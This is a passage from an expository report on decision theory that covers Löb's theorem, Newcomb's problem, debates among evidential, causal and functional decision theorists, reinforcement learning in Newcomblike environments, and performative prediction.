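One can also defend the conditional in line 3 as a way to predict the agent, though it is bad for advising the agent. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees the agent start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion.

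Another approach is to change the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include self-referential sentences, and presents two logics that avoid this. But Löb's theorem is sometimes useful. Critch uses his version of it to show that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In a simple case, each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement that both cooperate is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both cooperate. An agent that can't use Löb's theorem avoids the troll's trap but may be unable to cooperate in this way.

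### Testing instead of proving

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop the requirement that an agent work out every consequence of what it knows. They show the problem with this requirement using an offer much like Z.'s. Option a₀ pays 0.5 for certain. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. No agent can both know its own choice and always take the better option here, because choosing either option makes the other one better.

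Their theory evaluates an agent over an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option in every round and promises a certain reward for it. An agent is rational if it meets two requirements:

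- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward. If e is the estimate and r the reward in each round, the average of e − r over the first T rounds must have a limit of at most 0 as T grows.
- **Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also test it infinitely often by following its recommendation, and the hypothesis must fail these tests. Its record, the sum of reward minus promise over the tests, must fall without limit in the rounds where the agent rejects it.

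Neither requirement is enough alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 never has to test a hypothesis, because none can promise more. Together, they require the agent to test hypotheses that promise more than it estimates, and to earn what it estimates it will earn.

In the problem with a₀ and a₁, one hypothesis always recommends a₀ and promises 0.5. Taking a₀ gives exactly that reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.5, and so must its average reward. Since a₁ gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take a₀ in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The agent can still test a hypothesis that recommends a₁ and promises 1, for example in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each test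 lowers that hypothesis's record by 1, and the effect of the tests on the agent's average reward shrinks to zero.

The contradiction disappears because the theory uses only the rewards the agent actually receives. Taking a₁ would still have given a reward of 1 in a round where the agent took a₀, but the agent doesn't have to act on this. If Z. repeated his offer and counted whatever Adam's program chose as rational, Adam would get $10 whenever he took one box and $20 whenever he took two, so he would learn to take two. If Adam faces the boxes only once, however, the theory doesn't determine what he should choose, because any finite number of choices is compatible with both requirements.

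Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and reward estimate, pays the reward it promised, and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets them bid again later. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

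They also prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that pays at least a certain amount every time the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will be at least that much in the long run. The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, so two-boxers will not accept the theory as a neutral account of rationality. It also learns to cross the troll's bridge if PA is consistent and the troll checks nothing else, because each crossing pays 10. A troll that destroyed the bridge during tests could still stop the agent from learning to cross.

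### Play between two such agents

In game theory, a folk theorem shows that repeated play can lead to a wide range of outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove one for two agents of their kind who play the same game repeatedly. Each player's threshold is the most she can guarantee herself with a single fixed option, whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 1, which she guarantees by defecting. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than their thresholds on average, there are two rational agents whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, two such agents always average at least their thresholds, provided they consider some very simple hypotheses.

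So the agents can learn to cooperate nearly all the time and get about 3 each. Ordinary folk theorems explain such cooperation by the threat of later punishment, but these agents try to maximize only the reward in the present round. They can cooperate because the theory lets an agent reject defection if its tests of defection go badly. Defection averages no more than 3 in a player's tests only if the other player defects in at least half of them. Many other learning methods compare the reward with what a different option would have earned against the same move by the other player. Oesterheld and colleagues note that two of these methods, fictitious play and regret learning, always end in defection.

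The theorem doesn't determine which of the possible patterns of play these agents will learn. If both defect in 99 percent of rounds and both cooperate in the rest, each gets 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 on average. This is just above the guaranteed amount, so the theorem allows this pattern too.

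## Whether a theory is at fault when irrational agents earn more

If an agent's rewards measure its rationality, as in the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theorists have long made a similar argument, that two-boxing can't be the rational choice if two-boxers end up poorer.

### The argument from riches

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow considers a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. Over many rounds, someone who always takes one box can expect to average $900,000, and someone who always takes both can expect to average $101,000.

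One could add that rational people choose whatever has the highest expected return. But Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, points out that this return is just the evidential expected value, so causal decision theorists won't accept the addition. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow evidential decision theory are richer on average than people who follow causal decision theory.
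2. The best explanation is that the evidential theory gives rational advice and the causal theory gives irrational advice.
3. So in this problem the evidential theory gives rational advice and the causal theory doesn't.

Causal decision theorists accept the first premise and reject the second. Wells supports them with a case in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Blue-eyed people tend to take one box, and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers get rich because of their eyes, and each wastes $1,000. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem get rich for the same kind of reason if the predictor looks for a neural property they tend to have. The comparison isn't exact, since eye color has nothing to do with how people make decisions, whereas the neural property might.

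The argument also counts against evidential decision theory if both boxes are transparent. The evidential rule then tells the agent to take both boxes whatever she sees, so its followers usually find no million. People who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see the million usually get the million. An evidential decision theorist can reply that people who see different amounts face different choices, so we shouldn't compare their earnings, but two-boxers say much the same about the original problem.

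Wells thinks earnings are good evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. He describes a problem in which evidential decision theorists do worse even though opportunities are equal. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has already guessed which she will do and turned a light on or off. He turned it on if the box contains the check and he expected her to take it for free, and off if it contains the bill and he expected her to pay. In the other two cases, he set the light by tossing a coin. She can look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

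If the predictor is perfect, the evidential expected values after looking are:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

So if she looked at the light, she would follow the evidential rule and pay for a box she could have for free, whatever the light showed, and she would lose $2,000 on average. She can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000 fee not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gave both the same chance of the check, so the evidential decision theorist can't blame her losses on worse opportunities.

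If evidential decision theorists cite their greater earnings in Newcomb's problem as support for their theory, they must also count the cases where they earn less. Those cases don't show that two-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem. In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a series of choices in which evidential decision theorists predictably do worse. He adds that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other.

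### A problem for any theory

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct such a case for any decision theory X. The agent can choose a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The agent knows that the opaque box contains $2,000 if X forbids taking it and nothing if X permits taking it.

| | X permits the opaque box | X forbids the opaque box |
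|---|---|---|
| Take the transparent box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take the opaque box | $0 | $2,000 |

If X requires one box, followers of a rival theory that requires the other earn $1,000 more. If X permits both, the opaque box is empty, so followers of a rival that requires the transparent box never do worse than followers of X and sometimes do better. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one choice, so these are all the possibilities.

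This case is similar to the Irrational Man. If X is the correct theory of rationality, the opaque box contains money only if taking it is irrational. A theory on which agents should take whichever box they know contains more gives no consistent recommendation here. The diagonal rule gives one by comparing $1,000 in the transparent box with $0 in the opaque box. It recommends the transparent box, although the opaque box then contains $2,000.

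The reply about unequal opportunities doesn't help X, because the setup needs no predictor and the boxes contain the same amounts whatever theory a person follows. Skalse considers two other ways to defend X. One is to deny that followers of different theories face the same problem, because they know different things about what they will do. But then a one-boxer and a two-boxer who can predict their own choices don't face the same problem in Newcomb's case either. The other defense is that X is right to require the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it required the opaque one. But a follower of the rival theory doesn't seem wrong to take the $2,000. What is rational would then depend on which theory a person follows, and Skalse doesn't know how to make sense of that.

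### Fair problems

A third defense is that the problem is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, agree that no theory does best in every problem. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and no one else, but nobody would take this as a reason to adopt the theory.

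Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. Behavior includes what she would do, so a predictor may respond to her future choice but not to how she makes it.

| Problem | What the payment depends on, besides the option taken | Fair on this definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | A prediction of the option | Yes |
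| A predictor pays anyone whose reasoning follows evidential decision theory | The agent's reasoning | No |
| Irrational Man, if Z. judges Adam's reasons | Adam's reasoning | No |
| Irrational Man, if Z. judges the option | Which options are rational | Yes |
| Skalse's boxes | Which options X permits | Yes |

Some people will reject the first row. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says causal decision theorists will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He thinks the definition favors the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend.

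The last two rows pose a more serious difficulty, because two people who take the same option get the same amount however they reason. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of Fiona. Fiona follows their theory, and they find the game intuitively unfair to her. They would compare her result with what a causal decision theorist gets in a game that punishes acting like a causal decision theorist. But they admit they have no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

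No such matching is possible for Adam if there is only one correct theory of rationality. Z. pays for options that really are irrational, so people who disobey the correct theory earn more than those who obey it, whichever option it requires. The correct theory therefore can't do best in every fair problem, unless a better definition of fairness excludes Adam's problem.

### Rational irrationality

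Perhaps a correct theory needn't make its followers rich. Derek Parfit defended this view against David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the agent to have. Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises even when breaking them would benefit the agent more. He argued that people make agreements only with those they can see are trustworthy, so it is better to be trustworthy, and therefore rational to act that way.

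In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Taking it is rational, because the robber sees him do it and realizes that threats are now useless. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does no good, since the robber already knows what the drug does. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

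Gauthier can't claim that only his view supports acquiring useful dispositions. The view that people should do whatever they expect to be best for them also implies that they should take the drug. The two views differ only on whether the resulting acts are rational.

Parfit also argues that no version of Gauthier's principle does what Gauthier wants. Suppose a man on a desert island has made himself ignore all threats, so that a neighbor with a bomb can't enslave him. In a momentary lapse, the neighbor threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse. He later added the requirement that the man still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit replies that the disposition might have saved the man's life years ago, and that this is no reason to die for it now. If the disposition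 must instead be useful at the moment of acting, the man can rationally hand over the coconut, but people can also rationally break a promise in secret once they have gained from making it.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) describes a further retreat by Gauthier, who came to think that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if she had never committed to the plan. This view wouldn't require anyone to die over a coconut, but it would still allow someone who won the prize for intending to drink Kavka's toxin to drink it.

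In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell uses a variant of Parfit's story against Yudkowsky's claim that rational people never envy someone else's mere choices. Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore threats, and his neighbor Tom, who always carries out his threats, stops bothering him. One day Tom mistakenly threatens to blow them both up unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe ignores him and they die. Chappell thinks it was good to have the disposition but foolish to act on it. In the same way, a two-boxer doesn't envy a one-boxer's choice. She wishes she had been disposed to take one box when the predictor filled the boxes, and that she could then take both.

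Chappell also imagines a demon who tortures anyone above some minimum level of rationality. A commenter replied that such cases are irrelevant, because Yudkowsky's approach is meant for situations where outcomes depend on what a person would do and not why. This answers the demon case but not Joe's, since Tom responds only to what Joe would do. A defender of the approach can say that Tom rarely makes mistakes and that Joe's disposition was a good bet, but Chappell already agrees with that.

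### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers are in effect running different experiments. In one, we hold fixed what is in the boxes and vary the act, so taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. In the other, we give people different decision theories before the predictor examines them, and compare their earnings. People whose theory recommends one box usually get the million.

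Greene calls a theory success-first if it aims to do well in the second kind of experiment. Such a theory recommends one-boxing even if the boxes are transparent, but it doesn't always agree with evidential decision theory. Suppose a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Giving people a theory that tells them not to smoke wouldn't prevent any lesions, so they might as well smoke if they enjoy it. For the same reason, Greene doesn't credit a theory when its followers happen to be rewarded because of a prediction made before they were born.

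Greene also excludes problems in which people's payoffs depend on the theory they use, just as we wouldn't judge a flu drug by a trial in which someone poisoned every patient who received it. He finds none of the earlier success-first theories fully satisfactory. Edward McClennen's agents stick to plans they have made, which doesn't help if they first hear of the predictor after he has acted. Christopher Meacham's agents follow the plan they would have chosen before they had any evidence. To choose it, they need a probability that the prediction is still in the future, and it is hard to see where they would get one.

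Even a perfect success-first theory would not help Adam if Z. judges the option. Greene's exclusion doesn't apply, because Z. doesn't care which theory Adam uses. Whichever option the most successful theory recommended would count as rational, so Adam would earn more by following a theory that recommended the other option.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory develops the suggestion that an agent should imagine her algorithm's output changing. She treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A copy of her, or an accurate predictor's model of her, computes the same function, so she imagines its output changing too. She therefore cooperates with her copy and takes one box. She also smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion doesn't compute anything.

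Schwarz describes this as considering what would happen if functional decision theory recommended each option. This is close to the diagonal rule, but with a particular theory in place of rationality in general. If Z. used functional decision theory to decide what was rational, the theory's followers would compare $10 with $20 and take two boxes, while anyone who took one box would get $110.

Functional decision theory's most controversial advice is about blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a blackmailer can run a program that will publish damaging information and cost the victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causal and evidential decision theorists pay once they get a blackmail letter, so they are good targets. A functional decision theorist refuses even after getting a letter, so she seldom gets one.

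Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse to pay, particularly if the blackmailer asked for only $1 and the victim would never be in this position again, because she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that he can't prove this from premises his opponents would accept, but he denies that functional decision theorists simply do better. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do much better. Functional decision theorists do better only if we also count the cases in which they receive no letter.

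In another post, Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people who have endorsed causal decision theory choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed evidential decision theory choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Their meals aren't evidence of which theory is right, because the two groups didn't have the same options. Yudkowsky and Soares would also call the dinner unfair, since the host bases each guest's options on the theory they endorse. They would distinguish it from the blackmail case, where the blackmailer sends the letter because the victim is ready to pay.

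In Schwarz's best counterexample to functional decision theory, there is no predictor, and nobody rewards or punishes agents for the theory they follow. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so it recommends having them. A causal decision theorist with the same father stays childless and has a better life.

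He also thinks people can get most of the theory's benefits by having different desires, without giving up causal decision theory. Under causal decision theory, someone who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will also refuse to pay, and someone who cares about her twin as much as herself will also cooperate. But these examples change what the person wants, so they don't show what a purely selfish victim should do.

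Finally, functional decision theory still doesn't specify what else changes when the agent supposes that its decision function has a different output, a gap that Soares and Fallenstein admitted. Schwarz asks, for example, whether the function's outputs in other problems should stay the same. If they may change, the theory could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

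### What a higher payoff shows

Suppose the blackmailer in the blackmail example mistakes a refuser for someone who will pay 0.09 percent of the time. Someone who always refuses then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while someone who always pays loses $1,000. The two would do equally well at an error rate of 0.1 percent.

The $100 difference shows that being disposed to refuse is better than being disposed to pay, provided the disposition was in place when the blackmailer made her prediction. An agent who can become disposed to refuse before the prediction therefore has a reason to do so.

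A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in each situation, and the $100 is also a reason to adopt the policy of refusing. A reason to have a disposition isn't always a reason to adopt the matching policy. The drugged man's insanity helped him because the robber could see it, and a policy of burning manuscripts would have been useless to him. The inference from disposition to policy is valid in the blackmail case because the blackmailer responds only to what the victim would do, as the fairness condition requires.

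But the $100 doesn't show that refusing is the better act once the letter has arrived, when refusing costs $999,000 more than paying. That conclusion also requires the premise that an act is rational if the best policy prescribes it. Comparing average earnings can't establish this premise, which is close to the one about dispositions that Parfit rejected.

As Wells says, a higher payoff counts directly in favor of an act if the people compared had the same opportunities. That makes the Irrational Man harder to explain away than Newcomb's problem. If Z. judges the option and taking two boxes is rational, a man who takes one box gets $90 more than a man who takes two. Both men had the same boxes and the same offer, so the extra $90 is evidence that the first man chose better, but Z. paid him because he chose irrationally.

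## Training systems whose reward depends on their own policy

Reinforcement learning also works by comparing payoffs. A system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its policy to get more reward. In most textbook problems, the reward depends only on the situation and the act. But if someone can predict the system or knows its habits, the reward also depends on its policy. Different training methods can then teach the system opposite choices.

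### Learning to take one box or two

Suppose a system's policy is to take one box in Newcomb's problem with probability p. The predictor runs the same policy once, with its own random draw, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the result is "one box". The system then makes an independent draw of its own. (The calculation is this report's own.) The average reward for each act is:

One box: $1,000,000p

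Two boxes: $1,000,000p + $1,000

A learner that estimates the value of each act will find that taking two boxes is always worth $1,000 more, so it lowers p, its probability of taking one box. This makes both acts worth less, but the $1,000 difference remains, so the learner keeps lowering p until p is 0 and it earns $1,000 per round.

Another method is to try out whole policies and keep the one with the best average reward. For a given p, that average is:

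W(p) = p × $1,000,000p + (1 − p) × ($1,000,000p + $1,000) = $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 1, so the search ends with a system that always takes one box and earns $1,000,000 per round. Nobody gave either learner a decision theory, but the first comes to choose like a causal decision theorist and the second like a one-boxer.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an act more likely if it earned more than the alternatives, but this is not enough to get the second result. In the example, the ordinary version changes p in proportion to the difference between the two acts' values, which is −$1,000. But W(p) rises at a rate of $999,000 as p increases. The method treats the prediction as a fixed part of the environment, so it leaves out the $1,000,000 that comes from p's effect on the prediction, and it also learns to take two boxes.

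The result also depends on what the predictor knows. A blog post by faabian distinguishes a predictor that has a language model's weights and random seed from one that lacks the seed. With the seed, the predictor can work out exactly what the model will do. Taking one box then always pays $1,000,000 and taking two always pays $1,000, so even a learner that compares acts will take one box.

This may explain an early experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) tried unmodified learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. They found that the algorithms reach what the paper calls the maximum expected utility solution, which in discussions of Newcomb's problem usually means taking one box. A learner that compares acts would take one box if the prediction matched its actual act often enough.

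### What value-based learners can converge to

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the general theory for learners that estimate the values of acts. Its first example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, when other drivers can't tell which day it is. The careful days might have far fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips. But if the company makes all its cars careful, other drivers learn that they can cut them off, and trips become much longer. The experiment measured the effect of careful driving by a car that wasn't known to be careful.

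The model is a Newcomblike decision process. An ordinary decision process has states, acts, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. In a Newcomblike one, the rewards and probabilities can also depend on the learner's policy. The learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each act in each state, and mostly takes the acts with the highest estimates. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate, except for a small probability ε of trying another. A softmax learner gives higher probabilities to acts with higher estimates, and a "temperature" controls how strongly it favors them. Both usually explore less over time.

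The main theorem is about a learner that estimates the expected reward of each act. Its estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and it eventually almost always takes an act whose estimate is at or near the highest. If the policy converges, the policy it converges to must be ratifiable, meaning here that every act it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. If another act were better, the estimates would eventually show this and the learner would change its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take two boxes.

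The theorem depends on exploration. A learner that stops taking both boxes early in training may keep taking one box because it never learns that taking both yields an extra $1,000. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove the weaker result that all the acts a learner continues to take must be equally good given its policy. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and probabilities change continuously with the policy, but the learner may not find it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the payoffs are still 10 and 0, but Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveler does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average and is also the best policy. An ε-greedy learner can't settle on this policy because it always strongly favors one city.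 If it goes to Aleppo with probability a, its average reward is 20a(1 − a). As it stops exploring, it almost always meets Death and this average approaches 0, so its estimate of which city is better keeps changing.

Softmax learners can do better. In another version, meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and in simulations softmax learners reliably found it if their temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, and softmax learners move away from it whenever they get close. They prove that a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges in this problem.

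A simpler example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as the learner, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In simulations, the learners cycled through the moves, changing which one they favored at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the learners never settle, but have no proof. A learner would do best by playing the same move every time. Always playing rock, for example, would draw every round and average 0, while mixing evenly averages −3. But always playing rock is not ratifiable, because paper would then win every time.

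These learners compare acts while holding their policy fixed. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which a learner assigns values to policies instead and converges to the one with the highest evidential expected value. They also suggest learning a function that predicts the reward of any policy. This would avoid these failures in principle, but it was unclear how practical it would be.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies infra-Bayesian agents, which consider a set of probability distributions and choose the policy that does best in the worst case among them. The paper uses Newcomb's problem as an example and argues that causal and evidential decision theory both misrepresent its causal structure. Its title claims an advantage in the worst case, which is a different aim from maximizing average reward against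 a particular predictor.

### Adam's boxes as a training problem

The same method answers a version of Adam's problem. Suppose Z. can't tell what is rational, so he runs Adam's policy once and treats the result as the rational option. In the Irrational Man, Z. pays the $100 if Adam's own draw differs from that result, and in the Rational Man, he pays if they match. Let p again be the probability of taking one box.

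| Problem | Ratifiable policies, with average reward | Best policy, with average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | p = 0 ($1,000) | p = 1 ($1,000,000) |
| Irrational Man | p = 0.45 ($65) | p = 0.475 ($65.13) |
| Rational Man | p = 0 ($120), p = 0.55 ($65), p = 1 ($110) | p = 0 ($120) |

In the Irrational Man, if p is the policy's probability of taking one box, one box is worth $10 + $100(1 − p) and two boxes are worth $20 + $100p. Both are worth $65 at p = 0.45, the same tie that appeared when Adam had a credence of 0.55 that only two boxes was rational. Adam's tie disappeared as soon as he noticed it, but this one is stable because Z. now pays for doing what the policy was less likely to do, whether or not it is irrational. The paradox disappears only because of this change to the offer.

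In the Rational Man, a learner that compares acts can get stuck. If it starts with p above 0.55, one box looks better and its advantage grows as p rises, so the learner ends up with $110 when it could have had $120. A search over policies would find the one that earns $120.

If the system can't randomize, it only has to compare p = 0 with p = 1. The average rewards for these policies are the diagonal payoffs of the hypothesis table, so a search over policies follows the diagonal rule. The rule is better justified here than it was for Adam. The system really could have either policy and would get that policy's average reward, so comparing them doesn't require an impossible supposition about rationality.

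### Representing the difference in a graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows what each decision theory varies when it evaluates an option. A causal graph represents variables as points, with an arrow from one to another if the first directly influences the second. A mechanised graph adds, for each variable, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. For the agent's decision D, this second variable is the decision rule D̃. In Newcomb's problem, D̃ influences both the decision and the prediction, which together determine the payoff U.

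The evidential theory conditions on D, as one does when learning a fact. Since D is evidence about D̃, it is also evidence about the prediction. The causal theory intervenes on D, written do(D), which sets its value and removes the arrow from D̃, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction. Functional decision theory intervenes on D̃, so both the decision and the prediction change.

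MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories in two ways. The first is by whether a theory conditions, intervenes on physical causes, or intervenes on "logical" causes, where changing an agent's rule also changes the rule of every copy. The second is by whether it evaluates an act using the agent's observation, O, or evaluates a whole rule without using O. They call theories that evaluate whole rules this way updateless.

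| Theory | What it maximizes | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | U given D and O | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | U given do(D) and O | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | U given do(D) and O, with logical causes | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | U given D̃ | One box | One box | Cooperate |
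| Updateless causal | U given do(D̃) | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | U given do(D̃), with logical causes | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the agent's choice gives her no new evidence about the money, so the ordinary evidential theory recommends taking both. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, this earns $11,000 on average, while a rule of taking one box whenever the million is there earns about $990,000. The difference comes from choosing a rule without using the observation. Among the updateless theories, counting logical causes changes the recommendation only in the case with the copy, because the copy's rule is not a physical effect of the agent's. Among the theories that evaluate acts, counting logical causes also changes the recommendation in Newcomb's problem, because under the updateful functional theory, choosing an act changes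 the agent's rule and therefore the prediction.

The two questions also help describe training, because MacDermott and colleagues explain what data each theory needs. The evidential theory needs only records of what similar agents do and earn. The causal theory needs an experiment that assigns acts at random in a way the predictor can't foresee. The updateless causal theory needs an experiment that assigns decision rules at random. Nobody knows what experiment would measure the effects of a logical intervention.

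On this report's reading, a learner that explores different acts under one policy experiments with acts, and a search over policies experiments with rules. A learner can also be trained on records from many systems. Suppose half of them always took one box and half always took two, and the predictor knew which were which. Taking one box earned $1,000,000 and taking two earned $1,000, so a learner that only compares these averages will take one box. If it then continues learning from its own choices, it will discover that taking two boxes earns $1,000 more and start to switch. The source of the data can therefore matter as much as the formula for updating the estimates.

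Who assigns the reward matters too. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that try to get a high score from an overseer who scores each act by its expected value. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and he works out which one describes the agent's behavior in different situations. Suppose an overseer in Newcomb's problem can't see into the opaque box and scores each act by its evidential expected value. Taking one box then gets the higher score. The scores depend only on the act, so even a causal decision theorist who wants a high score will take one box.

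Mechanised graphs also show whether a problem makes sense. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent could decide to take one box if she sees that the million is missing and both if she sees that it is there. A predictor who fills the box according to her actual choice could then never be right, and the graph has a loop because the prediction and the decision depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making the prediction depend on her decision rule instead. The predictor asks what she would do if she saw the million, which has an answer whatever her rule is.

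### Models that change their own data

Predictive models face a similar problem. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. In their framework, a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and a loss function measures how badly the model fits the data.

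A model θ is performatively stable if no other model would have lower loss on D(θ), the data that result from deploying θ. It is performatively optimal if its loss on D(θ) is at least as low as the loss any other model would have on the data that result from deploying that other model. A company therefore has no reason to retrain a stable model, even though deploying a different one might have produced data that were easier to predict.

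Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is equally likely to be 1 or −1. (The equal probabilities don't affect the answer.) The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, but the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its average is:

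Loss(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), the optimal model. The stable model must match the probability it produces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε).

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If a company starts with θ = 0 and keeps retraining on the latest data, θ goes to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. When X is 1, this model predicts a 75 percent chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up, and its average loss is 0.1875. At the optimal value, θ = ⅓, the model predicts 83 percent, but heads comes up 77 percent of the time. Despite this error, its average loss is lower, at about 0.1833, because its more extreme prediction makes the coin more predictable.

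The stable model is like a ratifiable policy, and the optimal model is like the best policy found by a search. The comparison with ratifiability is this report's own, since Perdomo and colleagues use the terms of statistics, causality and game theory. It is fairly close, because retraining selects the model that would have fitted the present data best, just as a value-based learner chooses the act that is best under its present policy. Neither method accounts for how the data or the predictions would change with a different policy.

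Retraining often works well enough. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are also close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which stable models are arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, including one where retraining leads to the model with the highest loss on its own data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains that optimality is harder to check than stability because a company's data come from the model it deployed, and in general don't show how any other model would have performed.

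More recent results mostly concern stability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find models whose predictions can't be distinguished from the real outcomes by a certain kind of test, even though the predictions influence those outcomes. It proves that such models are stable with respect to standard losses, but adds that stability doesn't account for the different data that other models would have produced. In the coin example, the 75 percent prediction is exactly right, but a different prediction would be better.

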